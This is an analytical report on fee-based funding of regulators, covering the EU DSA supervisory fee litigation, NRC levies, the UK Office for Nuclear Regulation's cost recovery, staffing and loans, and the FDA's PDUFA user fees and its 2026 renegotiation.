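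Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023. The Commission had counted users with the help of data from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb (General Court of the European Union, *TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025), and had set out its counting method only in an annex to the decisions it sent to each company. The court annulled those decisions in September 2025. Its press release, *Digital Services Act* (2025), explains that the counting method was an essential part of setting the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a form of EU legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

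The court did not fault the obligation to pay, and it kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly and issue new decisions. The Commission did not have to repay the money in the meantime, according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025). MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reported in March that Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat had brought further cases, objecting to the user figures and to the Commission's use of a whole group's profits in the calculation. In August there was still no clear counting method, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*. Smaller services could not be sure whether they were above the 45 million-user threshold,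 which decides whether the Commission supervises them.

Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is a trivial sum for a company of its size. Companies will evidently litigate over small sums when they dislike the method or the regulator, so a legislature would benefit from deciding how to measure revenue, users or profit before the first invoice goes out.

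### Comparing the methods

The NRC's annual fees are the example of a fixed levy here. The last column covers Ofcom and the DSA.

| | Hourly charge | Fixed levy | Levy based on revenue or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability for the firm | Knows the rate but not the hours | Good once the regulator publishes the fee | Depends partly on other firms' figures |
| Predictability for the regulator | Poor if work fluctuates | Good | Good if the figures are reliable |
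| Incentive to over-service | Present | Weak | Weak |
| Burden on small firms | Heavy for their size | Heavy without discounts | Light, often nothing |
| Income when activity stops | Falls | Continues | Continues while firms have revenue or users |

Levies are less predictable than they look. The NRC's 2026 financial year began on 1 October 2025, but the agency proposed its fees for that year in March 2026 and published the final ones on 16 June. Ofcom also sent its first bills well into the year they covered, although it intends to invoice from April in future.

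Annual charges can also be badly wrong if the regulator bases them on a forecast. The European Commission charged platforms €58.2 million in 2024 for its work in 2025, according to Euronews (2025), but spent only €42.56 million on that work. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says it recruited staff later than planned. With hourly charges, firms would not have paid for officials it had not yet hired. Ofcom corrects such errors by carrying any surplus or shortfall into the next year's fees, which is reasonably fair as long as roughly the same companies keep paying.

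An hourly charge can lead to over-servicing even if inspectors don't invent work. A full-cost rule limits what the regulator can gain from billing extra hours, because they should lead to a lower rate the next year. But the rate is based on a forecast of chargeable hours, and a team that bills fewer hours than forecast loses money, so the forecast can easily become an unstated target. This might explain why HSE and some COMAH inspectors disagreed about whether there were targets.

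A regulator funded by a levy gets no extra money for spending another week at a plant. It may still want to grow, and firms aren't billed for specific hours that they could dispute, so whoever approves its budget has to control its spending. For the NRC, that is Congress. There is also a risk of too few inspections, because the regulator receives the levy even if its inspectors rarely visit.

Fees based on revenue suit small firms best, and Ofcom's threshold exempts most of them. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small company with a hazardous process may need more of a regulator's time than a large one with a safe process, yet under a revenue levy the large company pays for both. The small company also loses the modest incentive that an hourly charge gives it to write a clear safety report. A fixed levy neither favors small firms nor gives them that incentive. Every American power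 reactor owes the same $5.554 million, which is harder on the owner of a less profitable one.

Keeping an income when activity stops matters most to a permissioning regulator, because its specialists are slow to replace. If firms shelve their projects for two years, a regulator that depends on hourly charges has to raise its rate sharply, find other money or let people go, which leaves it short of assessors when the projects return. Hourly charges can also give the regulator a financial reason to grant permission, because it bills for assessing a plant either way but loses years of later inspection fees if it refuses. With a levy on the whole industry, one refusal makes much less difference to the regulator's income.

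The NRC's mixture works best when service fees fall, since annual fees rise to cover the loss and applicants still pay for the work they cause. It would suit a regulator with many established licensees better than one with only a few. Existing reactor owners have to cover the shortfall when other companies stop applying, and if several of these owners closed at once, the rest would face a much larger bill.

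## Turning fee income into inspectors

ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has been unusually well placed to use fees to build a skilled staff. Fees provide nearly all of its income, and it has more freedom over pay than HSE. But it is not allowed to accumulate a surplus, which makes it hard to hire people before there is somebody to charge for their work.

### From recorded hours to the payroll

ONR became a separate public corporation in 2014 under the Energy Act 2013. The Act gives it five areas of work: nuclear safety, ordinary health and safety on nuclear sites, security, the transport of radioactive materials, and safeguards (accounting for nuclear material to prevent its diversion to weapons). Fees regulations let ONR recover the full cost of most of this work from its dutyholders, the firms that have duties under safety law. ONR calculates the recoverable cost from staff time records,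 then invoices firms monthly or quarterly with a breakdown of the work.

ONR spent £105.7 million in the year to 31 March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Its income was £105.5 million, of which the nuclear industry paid £98.5 million. More than half of the fees, £58.0 million, were for licensing nuclear installations. ONR also charged £18.1 million for generic design assessments, in which it examines a reactor design separately from any particular site. Small reactors from Rolls-Royce SMR, GE Vernova Hitachi and Holtec went through stages of this process during the year. Security work brought in £14.2 million and safeguards £7.1 million.

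ONR spent £76.5 million on staff, about 72% of its total spending. It spent another £6.7 million on IT and £2.6 million on outside research. It also paid £2.2 million for security vetting of industry workers, and recovered that money from the industry.

Fees do not cover all of ONR's work, and several of the exceptions affect how many inspectors it can have ready.

| Work or purchase | Who pays |
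|---|---|
| Licensing and inspecting nuclear sites | The dutyholder, through fees |
| Assessing a new reactor design | The company that wants the assessment |
| Fire safety and some transport inspection | Taxpayers, through a regular grant |
| Prosecuting a dutyholder | Taxpayers, through a separate grant |
| New software and office improvements | Usually a government loan at first, then dutyholders over the life of the asset |
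| Preparing to regulate nuclear-powered civil ships | Taxpayers, through project funding |

ONR's power to charge fees stops when it decides to prosecute. From then on, a grant covers its lawyers and staff time, which came to £245,000 in 2025/26. ONR keeps the grant even if it loses, and if it wins, it gives the government any costs awarded by the court. Losing a case therefore doesn't leave a shortfall in its budget, so ONR has little financial reason to avoid prosecuting a company that can afford a good defence.

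### What the payroll buys

ONR employed the equivalent of 658 full-time staff on average in 2025/26, ten fewer than the year before. Many of them are not inspectors. According to the business and energy department's statutory review of the regulator (BEIS, *Office for Nuclear Regulation*, 2022), ONR had 320 regulatory specialists and 181 corporate and support staff in April 2015. By November 2021 it had 402 specialists and 230 support staff, an increase of about a quarter in each group.

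Part of the growth in support staff came from ONR's separation from HSE. ONR started with almost no staff of its own to run IT, procurement or risk management, and it borrowed a few HSE staff for finance and personnel work. Some of the people BEIS interviewed doubted that ONR needed so many support staff. The review advised the government to work out how many people future independent bodies will need, so that they have enough from the start. Under full cost recovery, the regulated firms pay for most of these support staff as overheads.

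ONR's staff costs rose by 26%, from £60.5 million in 2021/22 to £76.5 million in 2025/26, while its staff numbers rose by only about 4% between the November 2021 count and the 2025/26 average. A full-time post now costs about £116,000 a year on average, including pension and social security contributions. In the latest year staff costs rose by £2.6 million even though ONR had fewer people, and social security accounted for £1.1 million of the increase. Growth in ONR's income or payroll therefore considerably overstates the growth in its capacity.

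The recent fall in numbers was at least partly deliberate. ONR underspent its staff budget by £0.7 million, mainly because it had shrunk its workforce sooner than forecast. It may also be getting more work out of its staff. *Review of progress against recommendations in Post Implementation Review* (2024), a follow-up by DESNZ, the energy department that took over from BEIS, reports that ONR made productivity improvements equal to about 8% of its regulatory resources in 2023/24. ONR used the time saved to take on extra design assessments and other new-build work without raising its costs.

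If the 8% is right, ONR gained the equivalent of roughly 30 specialists without hiring anyone. But the figure is ONR's own, and the time saved on an assessment could come from less duplicated paperwork or from less scrutiny, either of which would please the company paying for it.

### Paying enough to keep inspectors

ONR's independence goes back to a 2008 review of nuclear regulation that Tim Stone carried out for the government, which was then planning new reactors. One of his main recommendations was an independent governing body for the regulator. The government first set up ONR as an agency inside HSE, then separated it in 2014. According to BEIS, independence mattered because it protected ONR from undue influence by a government that was promoting nuclear power, and because it helped ONR get the staff and other resources it needed.

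ONR already had fee funding when it was part of HSE. Becoming independent gave it more control over how it spent the money, including on pay. The government expects ONR to broadly follow public sector pay principles, but ONR does not have to.

ONR aims to pay in the top quarter of the market for nuclear roles. Consultants found in 2017 that it paid 40.1% more than the nuclear market median for these roles, and a second study in 2019 confirmed that its pay was competitive. But corporate staff earned 7.8% less than the general market median. In 2025/26 the median employee received £87,184 in pay and benefits, and a quarter of staff received about £108,000 or more.

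This seems to have worked. In 2022 BEIS reported that only about 20 people left ONR each year, more than half of them to retire. ONR's own estimate was that frontline inspectors stayed for over 20 years on average. ONR had ten priority areas for recruitment in 2016 and three by the time of the review, in cyber security, business intelligence and IT. The average age of its staff had also fallen from 52 to 47 over a decade, which was encouraging because many of them had been nearing retirement at the same time.

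ONR may be finding it harder to keep people now. Its turnover was 6.1% in 2025/26, or about 40 people, twice the number BEIS gave. ONR said that these departures caused no concern about capacity. High pay also creates a problem, because staff reach the top of their pay band and cannot progress further without a promotion. The 2019 study warned that up to 80% of staff could be at the top of their band within five years.

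HSE also charges for much of its work, but it has to follow public sector pay rules. In a discussion of radiation specialists and ordinary health and safety inspectors, BEIS found a pay gap of up to 37% between ONR and HSE for comparable staff. International Atomic Energy Agency reviewers had already raised concerns about HSE's resources in 2019. The Environment Agency had faced a similar gap and secured a pay deal to address it.

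HSE could recover the cost of higher salaries through its hourly rates, but it is not free to offer them. This suggests ONR's success in keeping inspectors owes more to its control over pay than to fee funding. BEIS did not examine pay for the engineers who assess chemical plants and offshore platforms, so their pay gap could be larger or smaller.

People told BEIS that ONR's pay also made it harder for HSE and the Environment Agency to recruit and keep specialists. An inspector who moves from HSE to ONR for a better salary adds to ONR's capacity without increasing the country's total.

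### Why ONR cannot save for later

ONR may recover its costs but may not make a surplus or charge in advance, so it has little money in reserve. At the end of March 2026 it held £7.8 million in cash, enough for about four weeks' spending. Two dutyholders, which ONR does not name, paid £33.5 million and £22.4 million in 2025/26, together 56% of its fee revenue. A quarter's fees from the larger payer would be about £8.4 million, more than ONR's cash at the end of March.

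ONR does not normally expect bad debts, but a late payment could leave it short of money for salaries. In 2022 it had a £3.5 million government loan available to cover such a shortfall, which it had not needed to use.

The ban on surpluses also stops ONR from putting money aside in a quiet year to pay for the next year's recruits, as a private consultancy could. When its costs are lower, it charges less. In 2017/18 it spent £10.7 million less than its budget because there was less work on new reactors than planned. In 2025/26 it budgeted £8.0 million for outside technical support and spent £3.6 million, partly because design assessments needed the help later than expected and partly because its own staff did some of the work.

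Equipment and software are also awkward to fund, because ONR can charge dutyholders for an asset only once it is in use and has to spread the cost over the asset's useful life. Suppose ONR borrows £6 million for a computer system that will last ten years, and has to repay the loan over six. Leaving interest aside, it repays £1 million a year but recovers only £600,000 a year from dutyholders. By the time it has repaid the loan, it has recovered £3.6 million, and it needs the last four years of charges to recover the remaining £2.4 million.

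In practice, the timing can be worse, because repayments may start before the asset is ready. ONR began repaying its largest loan, of £9.8 million, in December 2020. Part of the loan was for WIReD, a software platform for regulatory work that ONR seems to have started using around autumn 2022, judging by its remaining useful life. The loan also paid for other IT and office improvements, some of which ONR may have been able to charge for sooner.

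The government requires ONR to borrow from its sponsoring department, which until recently was the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), not a bank. The limit in 2022 was £35 million. To draw money, ONR had to write a business case each year and get it through several approvals at DWP and the Treasury, which both ONR and DWP apparently considered far too much work. The government set the loans in advance to fit its own spending reviews, so ONR could not easily change them when its needs changed. ONR complained that its loans went through much the same process as its grants, with too little thought given to how it would repay the loans. DWP replied that it had to follow Treasury rules.

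The sums are fairly small relative to the paperwork. ONR owed £7.7 million at the end of March 2026 on a working capital loan and four investment loans, and paid £243,000 in interest over the year. The rate on new investment loans rose from 1.43% in 2019/20 to 4.97% in 2024/25. The delay and uncertainty probably do more damage than the interest, because they make it harder to replace old systems that waste inspectors' time.

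### The search for a better arrangement

In 2022, BEIS recommended that DWP and ONR make borrowing less laborious, with clear guidance on what a business case needed and how long approval would take. They were also to assess the existing financing arrangements and find out what they could change without new legislation (Recommendation 7). BEIS also recommended that all three bodies look for other ways of charging (Recommendation 8). Dutyholders had complained that they could not predict their bills or see clearly what was in them, and ONR had described its charging system as "complex and cumbersome" in a 2019 analysis.

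Officials declared both recommendations complete in 2024. ONR had improved its budgeting and kept its 2023/24 spending within 1% of the budget DWP approved. It had also agreed a way to charge reactor companies for discussions before a formal assessment begins. This helps with new technology, because ONR can now recover the cost of its specialists' time earlier.

ONR decided against major reform of its charging because it judged that firms would gain too little certainty to justify the expense. It described its charging model as fit for purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the problems recorded in the same review. DESNZ listed work that ONR could not charge to anyone, such as some policy discussions with government departments and some international work. Research and planning for new technologies were also difficult to fund, because ONR had to show a link to existing dutyholders.

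This last problem is probably most serious for a regulator that expects a new kind of applicant. The regulator has to learn about an unfamiliar reactor before a company submits the design, and the operator of a 40-year-old power station can reasonably object to paying for that work. ONR has had to find money for it project by project. In 2025/26, for example, it received £256,000 from the government's science and technology department to study the safe use of AI in nuclear installations.

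A working group of officials compared ONR with similar health and safety regulators and found four ways in which they obtained more flexible funding:

- grants that they could spend on any of their work
- commercial income that they could keep and reinvest
- levies that were not tied to specific activities
- permission from their department and the Treasury to carry a surplus or deficit into another year

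A grant, a levy on existing operators, or permission to carry savings over between years would each allow the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to employ a few more specialists than it needed at the time. Carrying savings over would be the smallest change, since ONR could use what it saved in a quiet year to recruit for a busy one. A levy would give it steadier income, but existing operators would be paying to prepare for their future competitors. A grant would avoid that by putting the cost on taxpayers, but ministers may not decide whether to provide it until the next spending review.

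ONR considered creating a commercial arm to provide reserve staff for assessing new reactors, but concluded that using more outside technical organisations would work better. That may be sensible for a temporary rush of work, but ONR still needs enough experts of its own to judge contractors' advice.

The energy department preferred a larger permanent grant, possibly including money for reserve capacity, and planned to make the case for one during 2024/25. But ONR's main grant from DWP fell slightly, from £3.6 million in 2024/25 to £3.5 million in 2025/26. ONR expects grant funding to provide about 4.65% of its 2026/27 budget, which looks like an increase but would not pay for many spare inspectors.

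Forecasts of ONR's need for loans were no more reliable. DESNZ reported in October 2024 that ONR saw no need for capital loans that financial year or up to 2030, but ONR's accounts show that it borrowed £1.2 million for investment that year.

ONR began another review of its funding in 2025/26 in response to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025). The prime minister had commissioned that report to speed up nuclear projects without making them less safe. ONR has given its board a paper on the funding options, but it has also lowered its rating of the risk that its funding model would leave it unable to invest, partly because it could borrow from government.

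That source of loans is changing. In July 2026 the government announced that sponsorship of ONR would move from DWP to the energy department on 1 August. ONR does not have to repay any of the principal on its £2 million working capital loan until an event such as a change of sponsor. The departments were still discussing what to do about the loans when ONR published its accounts. The move also ends a separation BEIS had praised, between ONR's sponsor and the department responsible for nuclear energy policy.

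### Finding the people

At ONR's average staff cost, 50 more people would cost about £5.8 million a year, or roughly 6% of what the nuclear industry already pays. Inspectors would cost more because they earn more than support staff. The industry could probably still be made to pay, but finding 50 good inspectors would be harder.

Fingleton put the British nuclear workforce at about 96,000 and estimated that it would need to reach around 120,000 by the early 2030s. To grow that much and replace people who retire or leave, the industry has to recruit about 40,000 people in five years. ONR needs only a tiny share of them, but it needs some of the scarcest, including nuclear engineers and experts in safety cases. Companies need the same experts to write the safety cases that ONR assesses. If ONR hires one away from a reactor developer, the developer's safety case may be worse.

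Fingleton also found that several regulators offered pay and benefits too poor to attract and keep the staff they needed. ONR is unlikely to be the worst of them, given what it pays. The finding is more consistent with what BEIS had reported about HSE three years earlier, and it suggests that ONR's good pay has not solved the problem for other regulators. A reactor developer needs approvals from several bodies, so a staff shortage at any of them can delay the project even if ONR is fully staffed.

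New recruits also need experience before they can judge whether a risk is low enough, and training courses can provide only part of it. Fingleton recommended secondments between regulators and industry and more effort to record what retiring experts know. ONR has created degree apprenticeships and junior inspector posts, which should help eventually but will do little for an application that arrives next year. It could also hire replacements before its older inspectors retire. Its board approved money for this in 2022/23, but ONR did not use it because it found efficiencies elsewhere.

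Fees also do not guarantee that a regulator will be well run. The government's internal auditors gave ONR only "limited" assurance on its governance and controls in 2025/26. They judged that unstable leadership, stretched corporate teams and gaps in capability had made it less effective as an organisation. ONR's own assurance team found that it was still an adequate and effective regulator. The two findings are compatible because the first concerned how ONR is run and the second concerned how it regulates. Fingleton's broader complaint was that nuclear regulation had become too cautious and too attached to process, and hiring more people to follow the same process would not fix that.

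ONR's experience suggests that fees work well for funding inspectors when the work is steady and the regulator can offer competitive salaries. They work much less well for funding people the regulator will need in three years, because the firms that will owe the fees may not have applied yet or may not even exist. If pay rules keep salaries well below the market, as they have at HSE, raising fees will do little to fill vacancies.

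## Trading fees for deadlines at the US drug regulator

Unlike ONR, the FDA can collect fees for reviewers it has yet to hire, keep a reserve of unspent fees, and raise its charges when it expects more work. Drug companies agreed to this because, under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, the FDA uses their fees to hire people to review their drugs and accepts deadlines for reaching decisions. The arrangement expires every five years unless Congress renews it.

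Before the act, the FDA had a backlog of overdue applications and too few people to clear it, according to Andrew Kish, an FDA official quoted by Eglovitch (2025) in *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*. The FDA now aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for novel drugs within ten months, and on 90% of priority applications within six. Priority applications are for drugs that promise a significant improvement in treatment. Both periods start 60 days after the application arrives, so a company expects to wait about twelve months for a standard decision and eight for a priority one.

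These deadlines are for a decision, which may be a refusal. The FDA meets its deadline by approving the drug or sending a complete response letter, which explains why it cannot approve the application as it stands. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, said the fee pays for timely reviews and more reviewers but "does not buy yes".

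A late decision costs the FDA no money. The agency's guide for applicants, *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, lists refunds for applications that the FDA refuses to file or that companies withdraw, but none for missed deadlines. The FDA's main reason to meet its deadlines is that it will have to negotiate with the same industry again within five years.

### What companies pay

A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug, then a program fee every year for each approved product. In fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the application fee is $4,600,753 if the application includes clinical data and half that if it doesn't. The program fee is $416,857, and a company pays at most five program fees a year for products approved under one application.

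Applications for rare-disease drugs, known as orphan drugs, are normally exempt from the fee, and a small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application. If the FDA refuses to file an application, it returns 75% of the fee. A company can resubmit a rejected application without paying again, so the FDA gets no extra income from issuing a rejection, known as a complete response letter.

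FDA's *FY 2023*, a five-year financial plan, explains that the agency pools these fees and can spend them on any activity the law allows. None of the fees depends on how long a review takes, so a company with a confusing application pays the same as one with a clear application. It lacks the small incentive to write clearly that HSE's hourly charges would give it, but the FDA also has no financial reason to drag out a review.

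The FDA works backwards from the total it needs to collect. The law sets a base amount for the first year and a formula for adjusting it:

target revenue = base + inflation + hiring and retention + workload + extra posts + reserve + direct costs

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) works through the sum for that year.

| Part of the formula | Fiscal year 2026, $ million |
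|---|---|
| Base | 1,434.38 |
| Inflation, at 5.03% | 72.17 |
| Hiring and retaining specialists | 4.00 |
| Change in expected workload | 0 |
| Extra posts agreed in the last renewal | 4.86 |
| Topping up or reducing the reserve | 0 |
| Direct costs of agreed projects | 40.63 |
| Target revenue | 1,556.04 |

The inflation figure is a weighted average of two rates. The FDA's average cost per employee had risen by 5.45% a year, and this rate was given a weight of 63%, the share of drug review costs that went to pay and benefits. Consumer prices around Washington had risen by 4.32% a year, and the FDA applied that rate to the other 37%. If the agency has to raise salaries to keep its statisticians, its fees will rise a year or two later without negotiation.

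To adjust its fees for workload, the FDA first forecasts how many applications, meetings and other submissions it will receive. It uses staff time records to estimate how many people it will need. Managers then judge whether it could hire them and put them to work during the year, and the FDA converts the resulting posts into dollars. For 2026 its main drug centre expected 127 original applications, up from 115 in 2024, but the FDA did not adjust fees because it thought existing revenue could cover any extra staff. The managers' check is a sensible precaution against the European Commission's mistake of charging online platforms for officials it had not yet recruited.

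Most of these increases are permanent, because each year's increases for inflation and new posts become part of the next year's base. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives the 2027 base as $1,515,410,160, which equals the 2026 total before direct costs.

The FDA then collects 20% of the target from applications and 80% from program fees. For 2026 it divided $311.2 million by 66.469, the average number of fee-paying applications per year over ten years, and got a fee of $4,682,003. An application without clinical data counts as half. The average may have been too high, since the count was 45 in 2022, 50 in 2023 and 53 in 2024. If companies had filed at the 2024 rate, the FDA would have collected about $61 million less than planned, or 4% of its target.

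Collecting fees mainly from drugs already on sale gives the FDA a steady income, much as annual fees do for the NRC. It also weakens the agency's financial incentive to approve new drugs, because each approval adds a payer but the FDA then divides roughly the same revenue target among more products.

### Keeping taxpayers' money in the programme

Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) describes the fees as supplementing appropriations, not replacing them. Congress could easily have let the fees replace its own funding, as the British government partly intended with HSE's, but the law has three conditions to prevent this.

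First, the FDA can collect and spend fees only as far as an annual appropriations act allows. Second, it must refund the fees if Congress gives it less for salaries and expenses, excluding fees, than in 1997, adjusted for inflation. Third, it must spend at least as much taxpayers' money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation and with a small allowance for falling short.

Under the first condition, the FDA cannot spend $78.9 million in fees it still holds from before 2010, because no appropriation covers them.

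The second puts more than $1.5 billion in fees at risk if Congress sets the FDA's appropriation a few million dollars below the floor. This strongly deters cuts as long as lawmakers understand it, but if they miscalculated, the drug-review programme would lose most of its income because of a fairly small saving elsewhere in the agency.

The programme has come to depend on companies' fees despite the floor. At the meeting Eglovitch reported on, Kish said that fees paid for 7% of drug review in 1993 and 78% in 2024, while the programme grew from $135 million in 1992 to $1.7 billion. On those figures, taxpayers' contribution rose from very roughly $125 million to $370 million. Prices a little more than doubled over the period, so in real terms taxpayers are paying somewhat more and fees paid for nearly all the growth.

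These percentages are for drug review alone. Fees of all kinds, including those on medical devices and generic drugs, provide about half of the FDA's whole budget.

### What the fees bought

Some of the money clearly paid for more staff. The agreement for 2023 to 2027 funded 352 new posts. The FDA spent $1.14 billion on pay and benefits for drug review in 2024, enough for about 5,900 full-time employees at the agency's average cost of $192,601 each. The same calculation gives about 5,400 for 2022. Drug reviewers may cost more than the average FDA employee, which would make both estimates too high, but the trend should be about right. As at ONR, the payroll grew much faster than the workforce, by 22% against 9%.

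Reviews also became much faster. In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median approval time is now 12 months for a standard application and 8 months for a priority one.

The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, and it compares an average with a median. A few very slow reviews can raise an average without changing the median, so the comparison probably makes PDUFA look more effective than it was. But many reviews would have to be very slow to account for the whole 17-month gap.

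The Chamber also credits the fees with changing where drugs first reach patients. In 1992, companies won approval abroad first for 70% of new medicines, but they now win it first in the United States for about 70%. Faster reviews must have helped, but companies choose where to apply, and they have an obvious reason to start in the United States, where they can charge the most.

Once the 60 days before the clock starts are included, the current medians match the FDA's deadlines exactly. This suggests that the deadlines govern the pace of work and that reviewers use most of the time they have. But the medians don't show how often the FDA is late, and they leave out drugs that the FDA rejected on time and never approved. They also don't show whether reviewers working to a deadline overlook more dangers, which researchers have studied separately.

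Many delays now result from manufacturing problems rather than problems in the clinical data. The Chamber complains that the FDA sends too many complete response letters for drugs it eventually approves, and names manufacturing as a leading cause. Hiring more reviewers cannot do much about a contaminated production line, but earlier inspections might help.

### Paying to watch drugs after approval

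At first the FDA could spend the fees only on work leading up to a decision, not on monitoring drugs after approval. This was a problem because some side effects are too rare to appear in trials of a few thousand people and show up only once doctors prescribe the drug widely. A regulator that approves drugs sooner needs to monitor them more closely afterwards.

When Congress renewed the fees in 2002, it let the FDA spend them on monitoring new drugs for their first two or three years on the market. The 2007 renewal removed the time limit. Fees now help pay for Sentinel, a national electronic system for monitoring the safety of medical products. Citeline's *PDUFA VII Will Fund Pregnancy Postmarket Safety Update, Sentinel Upgrades, REMS Standardization* reported that the 2022 agreement would also pay for work on how drugs affect pregnant women.

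This work also counts towards the fees. When the FDA forecasts its workload, it includes annual reports on approved drugs, studies it requires companies to do after approval, and special safety programmes for drugs with serious risks. For 2026, its main drug centre expected 3,659 annual reports and 1,583 documents about follow-up studies. A regulator that charged only for approvals would need other funding for this work.

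But the industry now has a say in how the FDA monitors its products. Under the next agreement, the FDA and companies would hold technical meetings about Sentinel twice a year. At a consultation in April 2026, patient and consumer groups objected that the FDA had left out independent researchers, according to minutes from FDA (2026). They also said that the public meetings on Sentinel gave them little chance to raise substantive safety questions. Companies know their own drugs well and may have useful comments on the data, but it is hard to see why academics should not hear them.

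### Staff cuts and a shutdown

The drug-review programme lost staff in 2025 despite having plenty of fee income. In March the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, some 18% of the agency's 2024 workforce. It said that drug reviewers and inspectors would keep their jobs. But reviewers depend on project managers, policy staff and IT support, and some of the most experienced staff could find work elsewhere.

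The cuts soon affected at least one company. KalVista, which was waiting for a decision on a drug for a rare swelling disorder, said in June that the FDA would miss its deadline because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The FDA approved the drug in early July, a few weeks late. The delay shows that a company could pay its fee in full and still wait because the agency was short of staff. One late decision does not show that reviews slowed down in general, and the FDA also missed some deadlines before the cuts.

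Turnover among the FDA's leaders caused a different problem by making its advice less consistent. BioSpace reported that the agency had reversed guidance given to some rare-disease companies under earlier leaders. After the commissioner and the head of its biologics centre left in spring 2026, some of its recommendations changed again. If a company designs a five-year trial around one official's advice and the next official rejects it, a ten-month review does little to help.

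The shutdown did more obvious damage to new applications. Congress failed to pass appropriations for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2025, and much of the government closed until 12 November. Without an appropriations act, the FDA had no authority to collect that year's fees, so for six weeks it could not accept new applications that required a fee, even from companies that had finished their applications and could pay.

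Program fees are due on the first business day of the fiscal year or after the appropriations act passes, whichever is later, so the shutdown also delayed these fees, which provide 80% of the program's revenue.

The FDA could keep working on applications it already had because it could spend fees left over from earlier years. The law required it to keep at least ten weeks' worth in reserve, and it had expected to finish September with $299.6 million, enough for 10.28 weeks. That figure counts only the costs that fees normally pay for. If the reserve had to cover the taxpayers' share as well, it would have lasted about eight weeks. Reviews could therefore continue through a six-week shutdown, but a three-month shutdown would probably have stopped reviews too.

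A bigger reserve would help in a shutdown, but it would not prevent the cuts, because a government can dismiss staff even when companies are willing to pay their salaries.

### Negotiating the next five years

The FDA began working on the next renewal, PDUFA VIII, before either problem was over. It will cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032. In May 2025 the agency invited patients, consumer groups, doctors and academics to sign up for the consultation meetings that the law requires (FDA 2025). At a public meeting in July, Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said he would like lower fees to make things easier for small companies.

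Negotiations started on 4 November, during the government shutdown. FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, a log of the meetings, lists a steering committee and separate groups for finance, manufacturing, nonprescription drugs, drug development and review before approval, and drug safety after approval. On 13 November, the day after the shutdown ended, the finance group discussed making the reserve more flexible and changing the "triggers", the conditions that must be met before the FDA can use its fees.

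By 9 January the log listed 57 sessions with industry and three with patient and consumer groups. The ratio slightly exaggerates the difference, because sessions could be short and some were meetings of small technical groups. But the companies exchanged proposals and counterproposals with the FDA, while the other groups mostly heard about the programme and gave their views.

At a finance session in March, seven people represented the industry through two trade associations, BIO and PhRMA. They included people from Bayer, Vertex, Alkermes and the law firm Covington. The FDA told them it was drafting changes to the statute and would send them the text as soon as possible (meeting minutes, FDA 2026). In May, patient and consumer groups asked whether the FDA would publish its proposed changes. The FDA promised to consider it, since this would depart from past practice (meeting minutes, FDA 2026).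 The May meeting, the seventh and last consultation, was scheduled for half an hour to confirm that the negotiations had finished.

The FDA has some reason to spend more time with the companies, because they pay the fees and their staff know which steps in a review cause delays. The agency also turned down some of what they asked for. American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) reports that companies wanted faster review of requests to begin human trials in exchange for accepting a new discount for American research, and that the FDA refused to negotiate on this. Still, sharing draft legislation with the firms it regulates and not with patients seems hard to defend.

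In April the FDA had shown the other groups an outline of the deal. They liked the workshops on rare diseases and the promise of public hiring figures. But they worried that speed would overshadow safety, and pointed out that the agreement didn't measure whether the fees improved results for patients. Missed deadlines are easy to count, but nobody can know by the end of the year how many people a more careful review has saved, which is a good reason to start collecting the data early.

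After the negotiations, the health department and the White House budget office had to approve the agreement. The FDA released the result on 13 August 2026 as a commitment letter, which sets out the agency's performance goals. The letter does not cover changes to the fees because those need legislation.

### What the August letter would change

The main deadlines for reviewing drugs would stay the same, according to Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026). Most of the new commitments are meant to help companies avoid rejection at the first attempt. A company could meet the FDA to discuss its factories three to six months before applying for approval. If an inspection later found problems, the company could ask for another meeting, and the FDA could extend its deadline once, by three months, to give the company a chance to fix them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*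 (2026) also describes a process for giving priority to questions about the design of a drug's most important trials.

An outside contractor would study first reviews and recommend ways to reduce rejections, missed deadlines and extensions. Its interim report is due by March 2030 and its final report by March 2032, six months before the programme ends. If the next renewal follows the current timetable, the FDA will send its proposals to Congress before the final report is due, so the negotiators will probably have to rely on the interim one.

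The financial terms are less generous than before. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) reports a cut of about $56.0 million in the base for administrative savings and an increase of about $7.8 million for new posts. The net reduction of $48.3 million is around 3% of the 2027 base. The agreement would also:

- end the separate adjustments for hiring and retention and for extra posts
- limit the adjustment for workload
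- lower the maximum reserve, which is now 14 weeks
- allow a further change to revenue from 2030 if an outside assessment finds the programme has become more efficient

Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, called the deal the first in thirty years to become "shorter, cheaper, and lighter on hiring". The reserve kept reviews going during the recent shutdown, so lowering its maximum now is odd, though a modest reduction might do little harm if the minimum stayed at ten weeks.

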